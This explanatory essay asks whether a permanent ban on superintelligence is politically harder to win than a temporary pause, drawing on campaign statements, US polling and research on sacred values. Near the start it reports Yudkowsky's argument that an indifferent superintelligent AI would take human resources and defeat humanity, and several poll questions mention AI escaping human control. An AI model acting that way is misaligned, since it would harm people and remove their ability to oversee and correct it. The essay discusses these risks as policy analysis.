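# Is a permanent ban on superintelligence harder to win than a temporary pause?

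## What are the rival proposals, and what would make one more feasible?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies aim to build it within the coming decade. Since 2023 a growing number of scientists, campaigners and politicians have asked governments to stop them. Their proposals range from a halt of some months, while developers and regulators write safety rules, to a permanent ban on anyone building superintelligence. The question here is which demand has the better chance politically, not which is right.

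People want a stop for different reasons. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, lists economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and control, threats to national security and possible human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the problem for two decades, set out the extinction argument in TIME in March 2023. He argued that developers do not know how to make an AI care about people, and that a system much smarter than people and indifferent to them would put their resources to other uses and win any contest with them. In his view, nobody would survive to learn from the failure, as engineers normally do.

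Others think the risk is smaller, or worth taking. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, accepts that dangerous systems are physically possible. But when asked for his probability of doom in The Cognitive Revolution's debate *Superintelligence*, he answered 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot.

### From six months to never

A temporary pause is a halt meant to end at a set date or once specified rules are in place. The best-known proposal came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium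 if the labs did not stop quickly. Other AI research could continue.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause of at least six months but gave no rule for deciding whether to extend it. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers conceded that the wider work of governance would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They also reassured readers that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. These answers are in tension, because a pause short enough to prevent other countries from catching up would also be too short to complete the governance work.

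The labs largely ignored the request, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). When the six months ran out, the letter had more than 30,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed what had happened in the meantime, including a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House.

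A temporary halt can also be long. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival enough to prepare.

A conditional ban ends only if demanding conditions are met, so nobody can know when it will end or whether it ever will. The Future of Life Institute published the leading example in October 2025, and more than 71,000 people have signed it. They want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the plan must also have "strong public buy-in". The second condition matters because researchers could in principle prove a system safe and still face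 a public that did not want it. The text does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, has since proposed wording that does specify who would judge developers' evidence. Developers could build more capable systems once they had shown "a capable independent authority" that they could align, control and oversee those systems. Marcus (2026) quotes this wording with approval in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

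Yudkowsky's proposal is harder to classify as permanent or temporary. He refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME he called instead for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He gave no date or test for lifting these measures, so the moratorium as worded counts as permanent. But he thinks humanity could in principle survive building something much smarter than itself, given new scientific insight, and guesses that solving the safety problem could take 30 years or more.

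A permanent ban in the strict sense has no end date and no test for lifting it, and its advocates intend it to last. Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. It argues that no experiment could show that smarter-than-human AI will stay safe for ever. If that is right, any test would be either impossible to pass or worthless, and the only consistent policy is never to build such a system. The group also proposes a federal regulator whose members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve".

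| Proposal | Kind | What it would stop | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, letter of March 2023 | Temporary pause | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs refuse |
| Future of Life Institute, Statement of October 2025 | Conditional ban | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, plus public buy-in | Nobody named |
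| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Indefinite moratorium | All large training runs | No date or test given | By implication, the states enforcing it |
| Stop AI, undated | Permanent ban | Any model as capable as GPT-4, or more so | Nothing | Nobody |

The proposals differ in scope as well as length, so comparing a ban with a pause is misleading unless both have the same target. The 2023 letter would have stopped work that companies were already doing or about to do. The 2025 Statement concerns something that companies still describe as a goal, and its organisers want AI tools for medicine, energy and education to go ahead. Stop AI wants governments to destroy models that people already use. A permanent ban on a narrow target may therefore cost a company less this year than a six-month pause on a broad one.

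### A conditional text with an unconditional reputation

Much of the press simplified the 2025 Statement's conditional ban. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) opened with public figures calling for a ban on research and did not mention the condition in its headline or first sentence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) mentioned the condition only below the headline. Axios called the 30-word Statement a pause. The headline of CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* came closest to the Statement's meaning, with a ban "for now".

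Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, also described it as a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban" rather than a temporary pause, in an article that Asia Times republished. She then quoted the text, including its conditions. Signatories quoted in the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), disagree about whether the proposal is a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", merely a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that experts "want to ban it".

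Tegmark moved towards Russell's reading when he defended the Statement in a debate with Ball on The Cognitive Revolution. He compared AI to medicines. A drug company must satisfy independent experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it, and he would ask the same of AI companies. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark agreed.

The Statement's vagueness is useful to a campaign because people who mean "never" and people who mean "not yet" can both sign it, and they need not find out how much they disagree until somebody drafts a law. But it also makes the signatures poor evidence here, since they show support for some kind of prohibition but not how many signatories would back a permanent one.

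### Adoption and survival

"Feasible" covers two separate things, adoption and survival. A measure is adopted when it passes into law or, if it is a treaty, when a state signs and ratifies it. It survives if it then stays in force and is obeyed. Both conditions matter because a prohibition can stay on the statute book for decades while everyone ignores it. A pause has survived if it holds until its planned end date, or until the rules it was meant to wait for are in place, even if it achieved little.

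A permanent ban can be hard to pass but easy to keep, because legislatures favour existing law. Its supporters must assemble a majority once, against everyone who stands to lose, and after that its opponents need a majority to repeal it. Marcus objects to a permanent ban partly because only an act of Congress could undo it, but that is its main appeal to anyone who wants it to last.

A short pause can be easy to pass but hard to keep. Companies might put up with six months because their staff, chips and research plans would still be there at the end. But the pause would then expire automatically, and anyone who wanted to extend it would have to win the whole argument again. A permanent ban can have the same problem if legislators adopt it while superintelligence looks remote. Companies would give up little at that point, and serious opposition would come when one of them was close to building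 it.

The chance of adoption alone is a bad guide to choosing between a pause and a ban. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause has a 40% chance of adoption and, once adopted, a 20% chance that governments keep extending it for ten years. Suppose a permanent ban has a 10% chance of adoption and, once adopted, an 80% chance of lasting that long. Each then offers an 8% chance that development is still halted in a decade, so someone with that goal should be indifferent between them. But someone who only needs a year to write safety rules should prefer the pause, because it is more likely to be adopted.

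A ban's chance of passing and its chance of holding are probably not independent. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a demand this large could pass only if policymakers came to believe that their own children would otherwise die. A government that believed this would also enforce the ban with some determination. So a ban that passed would probably start with strong backing, but that is little evidence of how it would fare once the fear had faded.

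### Two opening hypotheses

According to the first hypothesis, a permanent ban is harder to win because it asks for more. Anyone willing to give up superintelligence for ever should be willing to give it up for a year, but many people would accept only the year, so a pause should have the larger coalition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but opposes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill announced in September 2026. He thinks a permanent and unilateral ban would be too broad and would leave the United States behind. He prefers Aguirre's version because it gives companies a high bar to meet and therefore a reason to work on safety. A permanent ban also has to overcome opposition from people who think superintelligence is too valuable to give up. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy,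 2026) argues that never developing it would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

The larger coalition behind a temporary pause can lose its most committed members by asking for too little. Yudkowsky, for example, thought a six-month moratorium was better than none but still would not sign a call for one. Investors also have reason to fight a pause about as hard as a ban if they agree with wolajacy, who expects that even a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. In wolajacy's view, progress depends on investors' momentum and would be difficult to restart.

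The second hypothesis is that a clear and final line is easier to explain, defend and police. Yudkowsky reported in TIME that when people outside the industry first hear of the extinction risk, they tend to answer "maybe we should not build AGI, then". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks.) Advocates of a pause have to say how long it would last, or at least what it is for, while advocates of a permanent ban do not. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked "Pause to do what?", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

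A permanent ban also has no expiry date to defend and no test for companies to claim they have passed. An inspector would only have to establish that a lab was building a forbidden system, not whether its safety case was good enough. Supporters of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international limits on AI, describe such limits as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree", because rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. That argument supports clear prohibitions in general, but the campaign endorses no particular red line, and a limit on what an AI system may do is a smaller demand on a state than renouncing superintelligence.

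The weakness of this second hypothesis is that a ban can be permanent without making clear what it prohibits. Ball argued in The Cognitive Revolution debate that any statutory definition of superintelligence would catch systems people want, such as one that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics and writes better code than any human but threatens no one. He predicted that legislators would in practice forbid the model after next. Tegmark answered that a law need not define superintelligence if it makes companies prove their systems safe. This may well be workable, but it gives up the permanent ban and again relies on a safety test.

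A legal limit on AI capability also has to be tightened over time. The usual proxy for capability is the amount of computation used in training, and programmers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less. Stop AI would begin by banning anything trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, about what it says GPT-4 took. It admits that this cap will have to come down and would rather set it at 10^12, ten trillion times lower. Yudkowsky's ceiling would fall over the years for the same reason. A six-month pause largely avoids this problem because methods do not improve that much in six months. Under a permanent ban, somebody would have to decide repeatedly what else to forbid, each time against fresh opposition.

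## Do voters prefer a permanent ban, a pause or regulation?

Most American voters would rather regulate advanced AI than stop it. But if the only alternative is no regulation at all, most would rather stop it until research shows that it is safe. About three in ten adults say that nobody should ever build superhuman AI, so a permanent ban seems to start with fewer committed supporters than a conditional one. It is hard to say how many fewer, because the polls differ in what they would stop, how long they would stop it and what alternatives they offer. All of the polls sampled Americans, so they are a poor guide to voters elsewhere.

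### How many people say "never"

The most direct evidence comes from a survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, the same month as its Statement. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The survey's term for superintelligence was "superhuman AI". Respondents read that its proponents expect enormous benefits and its critics warn of extreme risks. This is fairly balanced for a survey from a campaigning organisation, though the description included the alarming detail that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks.

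When Bryson Gillette asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 30% said it never should be. About 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controlled. Another 16% would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the firm classed 16% as ambiguous. Given rounding and sampling error, the first two groups are about the same size.

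The headline figure of 64% in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) combines two groups that want different laws. One group opposes developing superhuman AI until scientists agree it is safe, and the other opposes ever developing it. One sentence in the summary is easy to misread as applying the 64% to the first group alone.

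The split gives some support to the idea that a permanent ban is harder to win because it asks for more. Both camps might support a conditional ban, while only the 30% can be counted on to support a permanent one. But the 30% counts only first choices, and the share who would accept a permanent ban may be much higher. Somebody who answered "only once it is safe" might think, as Stop AI does, that no test could ever establish safety. Others might not care much about the difference between the two bans. Bryson Gillette did not ask these respondents whether they would vote against a permanent ban.

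Support for a permanent ban also depends on what it would cover. The firm asked the same question about "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Only 17% said never, and 40% wanted a halt until somebody proved such systems safe and controllable. Of those who objected to developing expert-level AI under current conditions, then, 30% wanted a permanent stop, compared with 47% for superhuman AI. People seem readier to say "never" to a more extreme technology, which is somewhat encouraging for campaigners who want a narrow permanent ban.

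Knowing more about AI also seems to raise opposition. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a short test on what AI can already do. On superhuman AI, 72% of high scorers fell into the "never" or "not until it is safe" camps, compared with 49% of low scorers. The report does not give separate figures for the two camps, so better-informed voters might favour either position.

The 2025 Statement does not specify who should judge whether its conditions have been met. When asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, the survey's respondents put international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a close second.

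### The same ban against two different opponents

Support for a ban depends on the alternative pollsters offer. The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked them to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%.

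The ban that the AI Policy Institute put to voters was much milder than the institute's label for it, an "outright ban". It would make building systems more powerful than today's illegal "for the time being", and developers could resume once research had proved the more powerful systems safe. This conditional ban would still be broad, since it would stop the next ordinary model as well as superintelligence. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives every question in full, and none offers voters a permanent ban.

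Support for the ban depended more on the alternative offered than on party. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. When it was mandatory standards, 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans did.

A parallel question about local data centres produced a smaller shift in the same direction. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57% chose to ban data centres. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety rules and job protections. The AI Policy Institute concludes that much of the support for prohibition comes from people who don't want AI left unregulated. That seems right, and it weakens the case for reading the 63% as a mandate to stop AI.

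Still, the 66% to 21% result probably exaggerates the appeal of regulation. The question described the "guardrails" option as requiring companies to build in protections against the worst dangers, such as AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon or that escapes human control. A voter who accepts that description has no reason to want a ban, because the guardrails would already prevent the dangers a ban is meant to prevent. People who want superintelligence banned mostly want this because they think nobody knows how to build such guardrails. A fairer question would mention that experts disagree about whether the guardrails would work.

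### Why nearly everything gets a majority

Earlier in the same survey, the AI Policy Institute asked whether companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 82% agreed while 8% disagreed. This is close to the Future of Life Institute's conditional ban, but without the requirement for public support. Yet 66% of the same sample later preferred guardrails to a conditional ban, so at least 48% must have agreed that companies should wait and also preferred guardrails.

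They may not have contradicted themselves, because the first statement concerned AI smarter than humans, while the later ban covered anything more powerful than today's systems. But the format probably also raised agreement with the first statement. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a pollster reads it to them, especially if they haven't thought about the subject. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. The other two statements in the set, on a guaranteed off switch and on getting Congress to address loss of control, drew 86% and 84% agreement.

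The Future of Life Institute's survey has the same problem, because respondents could support as many approaches to AI as they liked. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and about as many respondents wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals. An "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe had 64% support. (This 64% comes from a different question from the 64% who objected to superhuman AI.) More respondents supported regulating AI like ordinary software than supported the pause. Among people who work in AI, presumably a small part of the sample, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

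Questions about a single proposal therefore measure what people will tolerate. That is useful to know because legislators and referendum voters often have to vote yes or no on one bill. But before that vote, opponents will offer something milder, and the choice will start to resemble the AI Policy Institute's forced choice. A ban or pause that has 64% support on its own could lose most of it once opponents promise that a rival bill would provide safety without stopping anything.

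Whether a measure is called a "ban" or a "pause" may matter less than campaigners expect. The Future of Life Institute's "immediate pause" and the AI Policy Institute's "ban" would both stop development until it is proven safe. The pause had 64% support, and 63% preferred the ban to no regulation. The polls used different samples, dates and formats, so the similar results could be a coincidence, but they give no sign that the word "ban" puts people off.

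### A package that hides the answer

The highest support for a permanent ban comes from a poll that combined the ban with a pause and new regulation. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

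That 68% could reflect many different opinions. Some supporters may have wanted the pause and merely accepted the ban, while others may have done the reverse. They may also have taken "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond human ability, but Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* applies the term even to systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks.

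The result does show that a proposal with a permanent element can win support, even among Republicans, when voters hear of no alternative. It doesn't show whether the permanent element reduced support, or by how much. The Future of Life Institute's 64% for a pause can't serve as a baseline, because that survey took place a year earlier and sampled all adults. Data for Progress could easily have tested the effect by describing only the pause to a third of its sample, only the ban to another third, and the package to the rest.

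Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters a simpler question in late September 2026, and 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In the same poll, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Voters who oppose companies building it may not want a law against it, however, and the question did not specify a duration.

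| Poll | Sample | Proposal | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Development of superhuman AI | Several answers, from "never" to "as quickly as possible" | 30% never, about 34% only once safe |
| Future of Life Institute, same survey | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | Support or oppose | 64% support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban on systems more powerful than today's until proven safe | Ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
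| AI Policy Institute, same survey | 1,007 likely voters | The same ban | Ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause on advanced AI plus permanent ban on superintelligence | Support or oppose | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | Support or oppose | 58% oppose |

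### Slower, but not stopped

Pollsters with no position on a ban have mostly asked about the speed of AI development, and their results are similar. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% thought so in February 2026, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it faster. YouGov's polls for The Economist found 71% in early May and 65% at the end of that month. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an autumn poll by AP-NORC, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which found 64%, with 27% saying the pace was about right and 8% saying it was too slow.

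Discontent with the pace of AI development has probably grown since the first calls for a pause. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reported that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought development was too fast and 30% thought the pace was fine. The earlier and later figures come from different pollsters, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

People who say AI is moving "too fast" could support any of these policies, from a permanent ban to a few more months of testing before each release. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* comes closer to showing which they prefer. Its pollsters concluded in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development but not to stop it. This fits the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions, in which the middle option won.

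Other surveys also find strong demand for rules. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American technological competitiveness, found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* puts support for strict regulation at 59% in August 2026, against 25% for minimal regulation. The Future of Life Institute cites a Quinnipiac University poll of April 2025 in which 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Quinnipiac's 2026 survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found more concern than excitement about the technology.

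Support for prohibiting AI in general is much lower. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,000 adults could pick several policies from a list. Of these adults, 17.7% picked a strictly enforced ban on using AI, while 39.9% picked a tax on AI companies and data centres that would fund a payment to all Americans. The 17.7% is close to the 17% who told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI. Perhaps a sixth of Americans would prohibit AI well short of superintelligence, and the rest of those who say "never" support only a narrower ban.

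### Competition with China

Opponents of either a ban or a pause will argue that China would keep developing superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute's questions about a ban did not mention this argument, so support for a ban would probably be lower in a real campaign than in the institute's polling.

How much it would lose is unclear, because voters' views on competition depend on the question. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But 59% of Bryson Gillette's respondents called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. And when the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose a goal for AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic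 advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate.

An international agreement would avoid the objection that the United States was stopping alone. The AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards in a question that included the argument that China might develop AI without restrictions while America held back, and 55% were in favour and 26% opposed. But a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters found that six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act independently. A rival could also ignore an agreement, which would be a bigger problem for a permanent ban than for a short pause because the rival would have unlimited time to get ahead.

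### How firm are these opinions?

Changes in wording and method can move support for a pause by several points. YouGov used three versions of a question about the pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version. It told them only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one of YouGov's versions gave a figure of more than 1,000, and it included the views of leaders who disagreed. Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of adults would support the pause, 25% would oppose it and 20% would be neutral.

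The more neutral wording may explain the drop, but one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still found 60% support. The two organisations also used different panels and methods. In every version, more people supported a pause than opposed it.

A larger worry is that many respondents had no opinion until a pollster asked. In the same survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. The researchers warned that polls on such an unfamiliar subject might be collecting "pseudo-opinions". They also suspected that more extreme positions would have little mass appeal.

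Public concern has risen since 2023, but only a minority accept the central argument for a permanent ban. In a YouGov poll at the end of May 2026, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed with Yudkowsky's claim, presented without his name, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Many of the people who say "never" may therefore have other reasons, such as jobs or the power of technology companies. Bryson Gillette asked about six risks of superhuman AI, from human extinction to the transformation of society's values, and between 61% and 66% of respondents called each one a good reason not to develop it. That range is so narrow that many respondents were probably giving their general view of superhuman AI each time, so the figures do not help to identify those other reasons.

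Opinions may harden when people see AI's effects in their own lives. In June 2026 The Argument, a political magazine, reported that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where AI exposure was already highest. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters until they feel them personally. Yank-Jacobs feared that it might take a crisis to change that. If they are right, it is harder to win support for a ban on superintelligence than for rules on AI that people already use, because superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone.

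On 2 June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, chose to ban data centres from the city permanently. The Miami Herald reported that it was believed to be the first city to do so by ballot initiative, and that statewide bans had been harder to achieve. A ballot is better evidence of commitment than a poll. But people commonly object to data centres because of their noise and use of water and electricity, and a city that bans them can still use AI. The vote shows that permanence alone does not deter voters, at least when others bear most of the burden.

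Support for banning a particular kind of AI can also persist after people hear the opposing arguments. A survey by the University of Maryland (2025) found Americans receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI and an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Support for a ban on superintelligence might be less resilient, because superintelligence is harder to imagine than a weapon that picks its own targets, and far more people expect to benefit from it.

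### An experiment on duration alone

None of these polls changes the duration of a stop while keeping everything else the same. A survey experiment could do that by randomly assigning respondents to read one of three versions of a law that forbids anyone in the United States to develop superintelligence. All three would have the same definition, the same penalties and the same sentence about what rival countries might do. One would say that the prohibition lasts a year, another that it lasts until an independent scientific body finds superintelligence safe, and the third that it is permanent.

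Half of each group would say whether they support the law. The other half would read that experts disagree about whether mandatory safety standards would work, then choose between those standards and the law. That makes six arms, and nobody would see more than one duration.

The sample would have to be large. Suppose that 60% of people support the one-year version and 55% support the permanent one. For an 80% chance of detecting that five-point gap, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each arm is

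n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

Weighting a sample to match the population makes its estimates less precise, so 2,000 people per arm, or 12,000 in total, would be safer. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, split into two groups of 500, could reliably detect only a gap of about nine percentage points.

Existing polls suggest that the two halves of the experiment would give different results. Judging by Data for Progress's 68%, a permanent ban might lose little support compared with a pause when people simply say yes or no to a law. It could lose more when they can choose safety standards instead, because people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe could pick that option. If the permanent version lost only a few points in both halves, campaigners who want a ban would have little reason, as far as voters are concerned, to ask for a pause instead.

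Two follow-up questions would test whether the support lasts. Researchers could tell the one-year group that the year was over and scientists still disagreed about safety, then ask whether to end the prohibition, extend it or make it permanent. They could also ask everyone the original question again a month later. If many people changed their answers without any relevant news, most of the first answers came from people with no settled opinion.

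## Does an absolute prohibition mobilise people better than a limited one?

A poll counts everyone equally, but a campaign depends on the minority who will march, donate or change their vote over one issue. So a permanent ban could do better than its 30% support suggests if the people who want it are unusually committed. Psychologists have found that people defend certain values absolutely and get angry when offered money to give them up, which is some reason to expect such commitment.

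### Values that people refuse to sell

A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade for money or other material gain. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, called an attempt to trade one for something worldly a "taboo trade-off". They predicted that merely considering such a trade would outrage people and make them want to reaffirm their principles. The value does not have to be religious, and the paper's examples include racial equality and individual freedom.

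The first experiment involved 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Average outrage on a seven-point scale was 2.7 for the ordinary purchases and 4.5 for the taboo ones, though libertarians expressed little outrage at either kind.

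The students also rated how willing they were to volunteer against a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before judging the purchases and half afterwards. Among mainstream liberals and conservatives, average willingness was about 4.4 out of 7 for those who answered before and 5.6 for those who answered after. The order made no difference to the libertarians, who liked the proposal, or to the Marxists, who were already hostile to it. So the increase in willingness came from the political mainstream, where a campaign for a ban would most need it.

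The second experiment had 228 participants, who read about a hospital director choosing whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants were most outraged (5.7) when he thought for a long time and kept the money for the hospital. But even when he saved the boy, they were more outraged if he had agonised over it (3.4) than if he had decided at once (1.5). Other participants read a version in which the director had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. They thought better of him when he took his time, because he was weighing one life against another.

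These experiments asked people whether they would volunteer but did not require them to do it. Tetlock and colleagues point out that reading about the sale of babies may also have made the threat seem more real, which would make people more willing to volunteer even if they felt no moral contamination. They add that a community can declare a value infinitely important and still compromise on it in practice.

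### When a better offer makes things worse

Stronger evidence comes from people with something real at stake. Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals (*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, 2007). Each deal required a painful compromise, such as giving up most of the West Bank or the refugees' right to return to their former homes.

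The researchers first classed participants as absolutists if they rejected any trade over the issue, however great the benefit to their people. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees. The other participants also opposed compromise but did not rule it out in all circumstances.

A third of the participants, chosen at random, then read the basic deal. Another third read the same deal with a material benefit added, such as $1 billion a year in aid or a life free of violence. The last third read the basic deal plus a symbolic concession by the other side, such as an Israeli apology for the wrongs done to the Palestinians.

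The material benefit reduced opposition among non-absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it increased absolutists' anger and their support for violent resistance. The symbolic concessions, by contrast, roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters. They did this without making participants any more confident that the deal would work.

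The deals were hypothetical, but the samples were much better than usual. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which draws on the same conflict, contrasts random samples of people in a dispute with the self-selected American students used in most of this research. Sacred values can also form around issues that aren't religious in origin. Scott Atran, one of the researchers, wrote that material offers backfired in the same way over Iran's right to nuclear capability (quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts*, 2012).

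### What "not yet" gives away

If some people came to regard creating superintelligence as sacrilege, a permanent ban would have supporters whom companies could not buy off. Opponents of a ban will presumably offer jobs, tax revenue or a share of the profits. A larger share would appeal more to people who merely dislike superintelligence, but absolutists would see it as a larger bribe and be more insulted. A legislator seen considering the offer might lose the absolutists' support even after voting for the ban, like the hospital director who hesitated before saving the boy.

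A six-month pause is open to bargaining because anyone who asks for one has accepted that development will resume. A company can ask why it should stop for six months rather than three, or what it would have to do to start again early. It is hard to be outraged by such reasonable questions.

The conditional ban in the 2025 Statement falls between an absolute prohibition and a limited one. A safety test doesn't trade human lives for other benefits, so people who hold human survival sacred can still accept superintelligence once it is safe. But the ban does not rule out superintelligence itself, so companies can spend money on showing that they have passed the test, and supporters of the ban have to argue about evidence. A conditional ban can therefore have much of the moral force of an absolute one, but it is less resistant to bargaining.

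Even an absolute ban is poorly defended against promises of medical benefits, though it holds up well against offers of money. If companies argue that superintelligence would cure cancer, they are weighing lives against lives, and Tetlock's participants respected people who thought hard about that sort of choice. This is a serious weakness because companies already make the medical argument.

### How absolute is the nuclear taboo?

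The best-known absolute prohibition on a technology is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No state has used them in war since 1945, though American leaders in the 1950s expected them to become ordinary weapons. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicting in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them.

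Tannenwald (1999) argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* that deterrence, the usual explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons, is wrong or incomplete. In her later article, she credits a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons, which together stigmatised the bomb over the US government's objections. Under military tradition, weapons were neutral and only their use could be right or wrong. The prevailing view became that any use of a nuclear weapon is wrong, however small the bomb or remote the target. This created a clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons, which campaigners and diplomats had to defend each time somebody designed a smaller warhead.

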